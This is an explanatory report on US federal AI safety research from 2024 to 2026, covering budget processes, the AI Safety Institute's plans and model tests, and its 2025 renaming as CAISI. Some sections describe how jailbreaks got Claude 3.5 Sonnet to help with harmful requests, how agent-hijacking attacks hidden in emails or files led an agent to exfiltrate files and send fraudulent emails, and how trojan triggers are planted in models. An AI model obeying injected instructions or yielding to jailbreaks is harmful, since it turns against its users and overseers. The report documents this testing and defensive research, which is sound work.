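# United States federal AI safety research priorities, 2024 to 2026

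## How the federal government chooses and pays for AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems secure, reliable and predictable, and how to detect when they are not. Private companies build the most capable systems in the United States, but the federal government also pays for research on them. It tests models with its own staff, hires contractors, owns national laboratories and gives grants to universities. The direction of that work changed between 2024 and 2026. In 2023, alongside its executive order on AI, the Biden administration had set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A month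 later the White House issued America's AI Action Plan (the Action Plan), which included research recommendations.

No single document shows which AI safety research federal officials asked for from 2024 to 2026, which research agencies funded, and which they dropped. The priorities that the White House announces can differ from what the President requests from Congress, and both can differ from what agencies spend. The White House can therefore name a research topic as a priority that no agency ever funds.

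### From a strategy to an award

A research priority often starts in a strategy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, for example, has a heading that calls for investment in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability research explains a model's outputs from its internal workings. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the President's science policy staff, led the drafting of the plan, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing. The plan has no legal force. Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* that it offers recommendations for agencies to consider and does not require them to act.

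The priorities memo is more closely tied to funding. In it, the heads of OSTP and of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the President's budget, tell agencies each year which research to favour in their coming budget proposals. Earlier administrations usually sent the memo in August, when agencies are preparing those proposals, according to *White House Issues FY27 Science and Technology Priorities* (FABBS, 2025), a notice from a federation of behavioural science societies. *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025) lists interpretability, the controllability of AI systems, their robustness against attackers and better methods of evaluation among its priorities.

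They signed that memo in September 2025, but FY2027 did not begin until 1 October 2026, because a federal fiscal year starts in October of the preceding calendar year. In July 2026, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) set the priorities for FY2028 and mentioned none of those four AI topics. A topic can therefore drop off the list before agencies receive any money under the earlier list. Agencies may still pursue it, since Kratsios and Vought asked them only to consider the priorities "as appropriate", but they have lost their best argument for funding it in the next round of budget talks.

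Each agency then drafts its own research budget. The government has no central fund for research, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025) explains. OMB reviews, revises and approves each draft, and the result goes to Congress as part of the President's budget request. During this process, a topic can lose funding to an agency's other work, or OMB can remove it.

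An agency's overall budget can also be cut while the research topic remains a priority. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan objected that the White House had given the National Science Foundation (NSF) sweeping tasks, including investment in trustworthy and interpretable AI, while gutting the agency. His criticism of the budget request is hard to rebut, but it was less accurate as a forecast of NSF's funding. Congress largely preserved core research funding for FY2026, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

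Congress may accept none, part or all of the President's budget request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* for FY2025. An authorization law permits a programme and may set a spending level, but a separate appropriation law provides the money an agency may spend. The two amounts can differ widely. An earlier Congress had authorized $17.8 billion for NSF in FY2026, $13.9 billion more than the President requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) lists the appropriation as $8.75 billion.

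Appropriations rarely determine whether a subject as specific as interpretability gets funded. Congress funds NSF through broad accounts, such as "Research and Related Activities", and usually gives direction on particular programmes in the reports that accompany the bill. Agency officials make the more specific choices. Congress can also assign a particular task by law, as it did in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI.

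Late budgets and stopgaps can delay or cancel research that agencies had planned. FY2026 opened with a lapse in appropriations. Congress passed a stopgap in November 2025 and did not finish appropriations until the end of January 2026, four months into the fiscal year.

An appropriation gives an agency budget authority, the legal power to enter into obligations such as contracts and grants. Those obligations lead to payments, or outlays, as the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026) explains. The Congressional Research Service listed grant terminations, frozen funds and staff cuts among the possible disruptions to normal spending in 2025 and 2026. It also found that the administration's estimate of research funding for FY2025 was 5% below the FY2024 figure, even though Congress had held funding at FY2024 levels. It could not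 establish the cause, but one possibility it raised was that officials had moved money from research to other activities within accounts that pay for both.

In the last steps, solicitation and award, an agency publishes a call for proposals, researchers apply, and the agency picks winners. A priority goes unfunded if no call mentions it, if nobody sends a good proposal, or if the money runs out before the agency reaches a relevant proposal on its ranked list. NSF estimated that it would fund 7% of competitive proposals under the President's FY2027 budget request, down from 18%. Since August 2025, an executive order has also required senior appointees to review discretionary awards, which gives political officials a say in decisions where scientific reviewers had the most influence.

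The full process is slow. The Action Plan appeared in July 2025, the memo in September, and the FY2027 request in April 2026. The fiscal year began in October 2026, with solicitations and awards still to come. An official who wants faster results has to use existing staff and money, as Lutnick did when he renamed AISI and gave it new tasks.

### The agencies and their ways of doing research

OSTP coordinates research policy and writes strategies, but it has a budget of about $8 million a year and 33 staff positions, so the research itself has to happen elsewhere. NIST does much of its work in-house. Its scientists develop measurements and standards, and CAISI staff test advanced American and foreign AI models for capabilities that bear on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI cannot compel companies to take part, and Lutnick told it to make voluntary agreements with developers.

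Two agencies buy research by contract. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) belongs to the Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) serves the intelligence agencies. In both, a programme manager picks a technical problem, sets targets, and hires teams from companies and universities for a limited period. The agency can judge progress at set milestones and stop paying.

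IARPA's TrojAI programme, on hidden behaviour in AI models, illustrates the method. IARPA solicited proposals through a broad agency announcement and hired teams to build detectors using datasets that the programme had prepared for particular applications. According to IARPA, the teams worked in challenge rounds with results on a public leaderboard, and at the end of each round a separate test group analysed when the detectors worked. NIST and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory helped to build the datasets and run the challenge. This division of labour matters for the quality of the evidence because the teams do not choose the tests for their own detectors.

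The Department of Energy relies on its national laboratories, which have staff scientists and some of the world's fastest supercomputers and can do classified work. Several partner with AI companies. A laboratory with nuclear weapons expertise can examine a model for information about weapons in a way that few universities could.

NSF, by contrast, pays university researchers through competitive grants, with outside experts reviewing the proposals. NSF can name a theme in its solicitation, but the researchers frame the questions and may report results that nobody asked for. Grants therefore suit open problems such as interpretability, while in-house testing is better for urgent checks on new commercial models.

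### What the technical words mean

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves under set conditions. A tester might give a model fifty programs with known security flaws and count how many it exploits.

*Robustness* is a system's ability to keep working correctly when inputs are unusual or chosen by an attacker. For example, software that reads road signs for a driverless car lacks robustness if an attacker can put a few stickers on a stop sign and make the software misread it, without tampering with the software itself.

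A *trojan*, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and can set off with a trigger. In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels each one a speed limit sign. The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly but misreads any with a yellow square. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* explains that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would notice that something was wrong. Stickers on a sign can also fool a model that has no trojan. Johns Hopkins APL distinguishes the two attacks by when they happen. A trojan goes in during training, for instance through a model or dataset bought from someone else, whereas a "test-time" attack works on a model that the attacker had no part in training.

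The search for trojans also provides an example of *interpretability*. In the final report on TrojAI, Reese and 63 co-authors (2026) describe detecting trojans by analyzing a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. An analyst can look for signs of a trojan in the weights without first knowing the trigger. Other interpretability research addresses broader questions, such as which internal features of a model lead it to refuse a request.

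In the Action Plan, *control* means the ability to make a system behave predictably and as directed. An AI agent with access to an email account is under control in this sense if it drafts the messages its user requests, sends none without permission, and stops on command. The House Science Committee described the term slightly differently, as ensuring that AI systems remain in human control. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, attributes the recommendation to concern about using unpredictable systems in high-stakes national security work.

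*Assurance* is evidence or proof that a system will meet stated requirements in use. For example, an engineer might prove mathematically that a drone's steering software will never direct it below a minimum altitude, for any sensor reading within a stated range. Unlike an evaluation, which tests only some cases, a proof covers every case within its assumptions. It does not cover readings outside the stated range.

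### Why there is no total for AI safety

The federal budget has no single line for AI safety research. Most agencies fund research to serve their own missions, so they classify a project by its purpose or field. TrojAI can count as intelligence work, cybersecurity or AI research, and a study on verifying a drone's software may be classified as robotics or aviation. A single appropriation line also often covers both research and other activities, so even the larger totals are uncertain.

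The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) is the closest thing to a government-wide spending record. It sorts federal computing research into twelve categories, none of which is AI safety. The President's FY2026 request for AI research is $1.83 billion counting only the category named "Artificial Intelligence", or just over $2.8 billion including the AI-related portions of the other categories.

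Those sums include safety research under several headings. "Security and resilience of AI systems" is one of six focus areas within the AI category. It covers interpretability, controllability and defence against cyberattacks that use AI, and the Council gives no dollar figure for it. Evaluation falls under a second focus area. Robustness falls under a third, alongside research on planning and reasoning, which makes AI more capable. Outside the AI category, "assured autonomy" is listed under networked physical systems, and secure AI appears again under cybersecurity. IARPA is listed as a participating agency, but the funding tables have no row for it.

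Any total therefore depends on what is counted. The total is small if it includes only research on keeping advanced, general-purpose models under human control. It is much larger if it also includes all work on interpretability, robustness and evaluation, and larger still if it adds every project on reliable software or safe robots. Each rule is defensible, but comparing years means little if the rule changes. Official names are a poor guide to what should count. AISI dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2025, but its tasks still included testing for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities.

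The Council published the supplement in May 2026, about four months after Congress had settled the FY2026 appropriations, but its FY2026 columns still show the President's request rather than the amounts Congress approved. According to a footnote, the figures do not necessarily reflect final spending.

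## What the AI Safety Institute set out to study in 2024

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave NIST a list of tasks but did not mention the AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department created the institute the following month to help carry them out, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work*. NIST says the tasks include creating guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, writing guidelines for red teaming, and developing testing environments with the Department of Energy and NSF. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does.

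### The strategic vision of May 2024

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released AISI's strategic vision on 21 May 2024, as an international AI summit opened in Seoul. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* sets out its two starting principles: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science. The argument for the first is partly economic, because people adopt technology they trust and adoption leads to more innovation. The second principle matters because this only works if buyers can tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

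The institute identified several obstacles in its vision document. Researchers had no standard metrics for the most advanced models, so two laboratories could both call a model safe and mean different things. Methods for testing models and validating the results were underdeveloped. Coordination was limited, both within the United States and between countries.

The AI Safety Institute set itself three goals. The first was to advance the science of AI safety, and it planned to perform and coordinate technical research and to test advanced models for potential and emerging risks. The second was to "articulate, demonstrate, and disseminate" safety practices, for which it planned guidelines on evaluation and on reducing risks. The third was to support institutions, communities and coordination around AI safety, including a network of similar institutes abroad.

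The AI Safety Institute (AISI) set out to combine research, testing and guidance, which government bodies rarely do. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, a 2024 interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen asked AISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, why her staff should do fundamental research when NSF already funds it. Kelly answered that too many basic questions were open, including why models produce some of their outputs and which safeguards work best. She said research would improve the tests, and both would improve the guidance. She also pointed to NIST's long record in fundamental science and to her head of safety, Paul Christiano, who co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers.

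Her argument for combining the three is persuasive for a field whose methods are immature. But the executive order had set deadlines for guidance, and AISI had to meet them even if the research wasn't ready.

Biden signed a second mandate on 24 October 2024, a national security memorandum that did name AISI. It made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing of advanced models, before and after release. It also gave AISI 180 days to seek preliminary tests of at least two models before their release. The tests were to cover whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. The memorandum assigned nuclear risks to the Department of Energy.

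AISI was already doing some of the work the memorandum called for, and had finished testing one model before Biden signed it. Both mandates came from the President, and Congress had not established AISI. A new president could therefore redirect the institute without congressional approval, as happened in 2025.

### Access to models and outside help

In July 2024 Kelly said that all the leading developers had committed to work with AISI on testing, but only Anthropic and OpenAI signed formal agreements the following month. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced a separate memorandum of understanding with each company. ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024) reports that the agreements gave AISI a framework for access to major new models before and after their public release, and for joint research on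 evaluating and reducing risks.

Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. Kelly thought companies had their own reasons to take part, because a serious failure could hold back the whole industry. AISI could also give them access they lacked to government specialists in cyberattacks and biological threats.

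AISI set up a consortium in February 2024 to get wider advice. Its 280 members included AI developers, universities, civil society groups, and companies in fields such as health care and finance. By July it had task forces on biosecurity, safeguards, and the use of NIST's existing framework for managing AI risks. Kelly expected members to improve AISI's evaluations and guidance and help get them adopted.

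Raimondo announced the international network in May 2024. It built on earlier collaborations with the institutes of the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Singapore and with the European AI Office, and its members also included Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea. At their first meeting, in San Francisco that November, the members agreed on a joint mission statement and presented their first joint testing exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1 model.

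At the same time, AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, which it chaired. TRAINS brought together specialists from the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services to coordinate research and testing on national security risks, from cyberattacks to nuclear and biological weapons. This made sense because AISI's staff knew how to test models, but other agencies held much of the knowledge about weapons, some of it classified.

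### Draft guidance on misuse

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as NIST AI 800-1, was the U.S. AI Safety Institute's (AISI's) first guidance document, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model on which developers can build other products, and "dual-use" means that people can use it for harmful as well as useful purposes. AISI released the draft on 26 July 2024, the executive order's 270-day deadline. It was one of five products that the Commerce Department announced for that deadline, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).

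The draft set out seven objectives and 21 voluntary practices for preventing deliberate misuse. Kelly's examples of misuse were more powerful cyberattacks, the development of chemical and biological weapons, and synthetic images of events that never happened.

Much of the criticism was about what AISI had left out. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, welcomed the draft in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) but asked for future guidance on accidents and misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, so it can do harm even when no user wants it to. A legal commentary on Mondaq noted that the draft also omitted bias, discrimination and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, objected to the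 focus on a model's initial developer and wanted the guidance to cover others in the supply chain, such as the companies that adapt or deploy the model.

SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, argued that developers could not yet measure some misuse risks well, and that AISI should label a practice "aspirational" wherever it had no technical guidance to offer. AISI itself had named underdeveloped testing methods as a central problem two months earlier.

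NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that AISI issued a second draft of the guidance in January 2025, after receiving comments from more than 70 experts. AISI invited further comments until 15 March, so the guidance was unfinished when the Biden administration left office.

### How AISI and UK AISI tested two models

AISI and UK AISI separately tested two models before their release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released on 22 October 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (released on 5 December), and shared their findings with the developers. The institutes published a long technical report on Sonnet in November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and another on o1 in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

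For many tasks, the testers turned the model into an agent, a system that can take actions as well as answer questions. Their software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with a command, such as a line of code to run. The software ran the command inside an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back. This repeated until the model finished the task or reached its step limit. Staff first tried this on practice tasks and fixed any faults that might have reduced the model's performance.

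Many results are "Pass@10" scores, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. This measure suits hacking, where an attacker can often see immediately whether an attempt has worked and try again. The testers gave most averages with a standard error, roughly the spread of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For 40 tasks and a success rate near one third, the standard error is seven to eight percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

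Both institutes also ran older models through the same tests to see what each new release added to what the public could already use. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its June 2024 version, OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in some tests, o1-preview. They compared o1 with all four of these models. The comparisons were not quite even, because the testers had tuned their agents mainly for Sonnet in the first exercise, and the early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers adapted the agents to help o1 recover from errors, but warned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might score higher.

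| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (AISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks for a technical non-expert (UK AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks for an apprentice (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine learning models (AISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
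| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

### Results on hacking, biology and AI development

AISI's hacking challenges came from Cybench, a public benchmark that draws on four professional competitions. In each challenge, the contestant has to break into a system or decode data to find a hidden piece of text. The benchmark records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, which ranges from two minutes to almost 25 hours. No model in either exercise solved a challenge that had taken the first team longer than 75 minutes.

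Sonnet trailed by one challenge on this benchmark, solving 13 against 14. OpenAI's o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, another in three attempts, and the third in only one. These results are some evidence, though limited, of a new ability in cryptography. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also reviewed the models' step-by-step records to judge how realistic the challenges were and how the models' strengths might carry over to real attacks.

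UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which its staff and outside experts had written privately to reduce the risk that a model had seen the answers in its training data. Experts graded each task by the skill it required, from "technical non-expert", such as an ordinary software engineer, to an expert with deep experience. On the 14 tasks at apprentice level, which means one to three years in cybersecurity, the upgraded Sonnet again solved one more than its predecessor.

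The o1 report's summary gives o1 46% on the apprentice tasks, but its results section gives 36%. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* also gives 36%, which is almost certainly the correct figure.

UK AISI also looked at what help a model needed after it had failed alone. On one hard task, Sonnet consistently found two of three security flaws but could not exploit the one in the cryptography, even with extra hints. On another, it failed to write working attack code even after testers gave it the strategy and part of the code. Although there were only a few of these trials, they show the model's usefulness to a criminal better than a pass rate does, since a real attacker would step in when the model got stuck.

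To test biology, AISI used five question sets from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark on practical laboratory research, and compared the models with PhD-level experts. The questions covered DNA and protein sequences, molecular cloning, laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in research papers. With sequence-analysis software, Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on the sequence questions. It matched them on tables and did significantly worse on the other three sets. The same software brought o1 close to the experts on sequences. Testing without tools would have missed much of what a user could do with either model.

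Multiple-choice questions can also overstate a model's ability, because it may reach the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones. For o1, AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to supply its own answer, and scores generally fell. Some wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379. AISI did not test knowledge of biological weapons in either exercise. It remained uncertain how the scores related to real risks, and thought studies of people doing laboratory work with a model's help would be better evidence. UK AISI also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

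AISI measured skill in AI development by asking each model to improve the quality or speed of several small machine learning systems. A score of 0% meant no improvement on a simple starting point, and 100% usually meant matching the best human entry. Sonnet's lead over its predecessor was not statistically significant. A month later, AISI retested the same Sonnet model with longer attempts and a slightly different set of tasks, and it scored 49% instead of 57%. The new set-up changed the score by about as much as the gap between competing models.

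Faults in tool use probably account for some of o1's weak results. In one UK AISI exercise, where the tools themselves might contain bugs, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and its preview version in 73%. This gap does not establish that o1 was the weaker model.

All these scores are now out of date, and the 2024 tests remain useful mainly as a record of method. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

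### Tests of Sonnet's safeguards

The Sonnet exercise also tested whether jailbreaks could get the model to help with harmful requests, a test the institutes did not repeat for o1. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and jailbreaks are prompts written to get around the refusals. AISI sent Sonnet requests from a public dataset, covering cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and other illegal activities. It used four jailbreaks, all public or based on public techniques. An AI model scored each answer from 1 for no help to 5 for exceptional help.

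Without a jailbreak, 98% of Sonnet's answers scored 1, while with any of the four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5. AISI had compared the grader's scores with those of its own staff on 50 answers. The scores matched exactly on 32 answers and were within one point of each other on 47. Individual scores are therefore rough, but the difference the jailbreaks made is much too large for grading errors to explain.

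UK AISI reached the same conclusion using a different method. It tested the new Sonnet with an unchanged jailbreak that it had written for the earlier one. Sonnet complied with 78% of harmful requests from the public dataset on a single attempt, and with 98% at least once in five attempts. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as more willing to comply, but this one barely affected Sonnet's accuracy on difficult science questions, which fell from 60.6% to 60.1%. In a separate test with harmful tasks for agents, a simple prompt raised compliance from 13% to 84%.

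UK AISI judged that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes noted that other models had shown similar weaknesses, and that a company has other ways to prevent misuse, which the institutes did not test. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* cautioned that the findings alone could not establish how risky the model was. Neither institute said whether Anthropic should release it.

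### The study of agent hijacking

In January 2025 AISI published a study of agent hijacking, which now appears under the institute's later name, CAISI, as *Technical Blog*. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website, and an agent that reads them while working for a user follows them. These attacks work because an agent receives its developer's instructions and outside data together, with no firm boundary between them.

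AISI built on AgentDojo, a public test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. The framework simulates a workplace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each trial the agent has a legitimate task from its user and comes across data containing an attack. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. AISI chose the upgraded Sonnet as the agent's model because it was among the best at resisting the attacks already in AgentDojo.

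AISI staff and red teamers from UK AISI then wrote new attacks aimed at that model. They developed the attacks on some of the workplace tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one, and the new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings. The model's resistance to known attacks had therefore been a poor guide to how it would fare against someone who studied it.

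AISI also added more harmful tasks to the framework, including running an untrusted program, sending out a user's files in bulk and sending personalised fraudulent emails. It frequently got the agent to do each of these. Across five tasks of varying seriousness, the average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks differed widely. AISI argued that an average can hide the risks that matter most. For example, stealing a large amount of data worked less often than sending a harmless email, but would do far more damage.

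AISI also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80% by trying each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The 80% rate suggests that the agent resisted some attacks consistently and others only by luck, which AISI could not have learned from a single attempt at each.

The hijacking study came closer than anything else AISI published in this period to the cycle of research and testing that Kelly had described. It produced a finding about how to test, and AISI released the improved framework as *AgentDojo-Inspect* so that other researchers could check and extend the work. However, the study covered only one model, and AISI left the evaluation of defences for later.

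### Promises without a finished product

By January 2025, AISI had tested one advanced model from each of two companies before release, as it had promised. Several of its other plans had produced less, and it had no standard metrics to offer. For its published tests, it had used other researchers' benchmarks, correcting faults and adding tasks. Other parts of NIST had contributed to the executive order's evaluation tasks with Dioptra, free software for measuring how attacks degrade an AI system, and ARIA, a programme for testing AI's effects in its social setting. Neither gave developers an agreed way to decide whether an advanced model was safe enough.

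NIST had published a final report on synthetic content in November 2024, covering ways to label and detect AI-generated material. The misuse guidelines were in their second draft. There was no draft guidance on accidents or misalignment, although the October memorandum had asked AISI to test whether models could act maliciously on their own.

AISI had produced the least toward its research goal. It had improved the study of agent hijacking but had published nothing on why models produce the outputs they do, although Kelly had given that question as a reason for the institute to have researchers. Its joint work with Anthropic and OpenAI on reducing risks had not yet led to a published method. TRAINS, only two months old, had released no test results, and outsiders might never have seen them because some of its work would involve classified information.

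## What changed when the institute became CAISI

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. AISI lost its main instructions, but it stayed open because the Commerce Department had created it and could keep it running without the order. The administration began to change AISI's work well before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it, four and a half months after the revocation.

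### The months before the renaming

Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, announced her departure in February 2025. That month Vice President JD Vance attended an AI summit in Paris, and Reuters reported that nobody from the institute would go with him, according to NBC News's *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. Vance told the summit that international rules should foster AI rather than strangle it, and he wanted AI to be free from "ideological bias", two ideas that soon influenced the institute.

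The staff also had reason to fear for their jobs. GZERO Media's *Trump plans firings at NIST, tasked with overseeing AI* warned that because AISI dated only from 2023, it was especially exposed to cuts among probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with weak job protection. Fortune (2025) noted that deep cuts to AISI would contrast with Lutnick's confirmation hearing three weeks earlier, when he had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI. Both reports covered planned cuts, so they are poor evidence of how many people AISI lost.

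The subjects of the research changed in early March, when NIST sent members of AISI's consortium an updated cooperative research agreement. WIRED described the new terms in *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, which EMEA Tribune republished. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It had also removed the development of tools to authenticate content, trace its origin and label synthetic material, four months after finishing its report on synthetic content. NIST now asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

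Biometric Update traced the new wording to a January 2025 executive order in which Trump called for AI systems free from ideological bias and "engineered social agendas". It also reported that NIST had told consortium members to remove all references to safety, responsibility and fairness from their objectives. WIRED's account is narrower and more specific, and is probably more reliable. NIST had stopped asking members to study fairness, but they could still do so.

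*AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) objected to treating bias as a matter of ideology. The objection is strong for the bias that fairness researchers usually study. They can count how often a face recognition system misidentifies people from different groups, and the count does not depend on the researchers' politics. Political slant in a chatbot's answers is harder to measure, because the tester first has to decide what a neutral answer would be. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported in April that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach NIST's scientists and raised questions about how Republican priorities could shape their studies of powerful AI systems.

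### The June statement beside the 2024 plans

Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". It is hard to find anything at AISI that fits his complaint. The institute had no power to regulate, its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were not binding, and its guidance on misuse was a voluntary draft.

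The announcement listed six tasks for CAISI, which remained inside NIST. Several continued AISI's work from 2024, and others were new.

| Subject | AISI's plans and work in 2024 | CAISI's tasks in June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Potential and emerging risks of advanced models | Unclassified tests of "demonstrable" national security risks | Kept, with a narrower focus |
| Guidance | Evaluating models and reducing risks | Measuring and improving security; help with voluntary standards | Kept, with a narrower focus |
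| Companies | Voluntary agreements with two developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept and widened |
| Other agencies | The TRAINS task force on national security | Joint work on methods and tests | Kept |
| Research | Performing and coordinating research on the science of AI safety | Collaborative research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI | Reduced |
| Foreign AI | No separate goal | Capabilities, adoption, security flaws and foreign influence | Added |
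| Foreign governments | A network of institutes to coordinate on safety | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" | New aim |

Testing was the part of AISI's work that most clearly continued under CAISI. AISI had measured models' hacking and biology skills in 2024, and Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also remained the industry's main government contact for testing, a role Biden had given AISI in his October 2024 memorandum.

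The word "demonstrable" could still greatly affect what CAISI studies. A tester can demonstrate that a model finds security flaws by giving it software that contains some. Demonstrating in advance that a future model might evade its developers' control is much harder, so a strict reading of the word would delay that research until the danger was already visible. Biden's memorandum had asked for tests of whether a model could act maliciously on its own or automate the development of other dangerous models. Lutnick mentioned neither, but he introduced his three examples with "such as", which left CAISI's staff room to add others.

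Two of the six tasks dealt with foreign systems. One was to compare American models with those of adversaries, follow the adoption of foreign AI and assess the state of international competition. The other was to search adversaries' systems for security flaws, foreign influence and "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". Searching for backdoors is safety research, and methods that work on a Chinese model should also work on an American one. Tracking which country is ahead is closer to economic intelligence. In 2026, CAISI assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

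The institute's international role changed the most. In 2024 AISI brought together similar institutes from other countries to agree on methods and run joint tests. Lutnick instead told CAISI to guard American technology against foreign regulation and to help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". CAISI has still carried out joint work with UK AISI, and NIST has since published practices for measuring AI from the network AISI started, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. A government can share testing methods with its allies while opposing their laws, but the allies may be warier of an agency that does both.

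Of AISI's goals, research was cut back the most. Lutnick gave CAISI no task comparable to AISI's plan to advance the science of AI safety. He mentioned research in connection with companies and their commercial systems, and asked CAISI to work with other agencies on evaluation methods. AISI had published little towards its plan, so the change mostly ended an ambition rather than existing work.

### Individual rights and harms to society

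Lutnick's announcement leaves out individual rights, fairness, privacy, discrimination and misinformation without explanation. The word "safety" appears only in the institute's former name. By contrast, when the British government renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would stop working on bias and disinformation, as Fortune reported.

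The omission had a limited effect on AISI's own testing, since none of the institute's published tests in 2024 had covered these subjects. Its draft guidance on misuse had also left out bias and discrimination. AISI could have taken up such harms later under its open-ended plan to study "potential and emerging risks," but the June list made that much less likely. The larger losses were in parts of NIST's work that already included these subjects, such as the consortium.

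The consortium changed again on 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and called for new members. Its stated focus is now AI measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI technology. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. Of the six new groups, only the one on chemical and biological security, which NIST said it was "restarting", clearly continues a task force from 2024.

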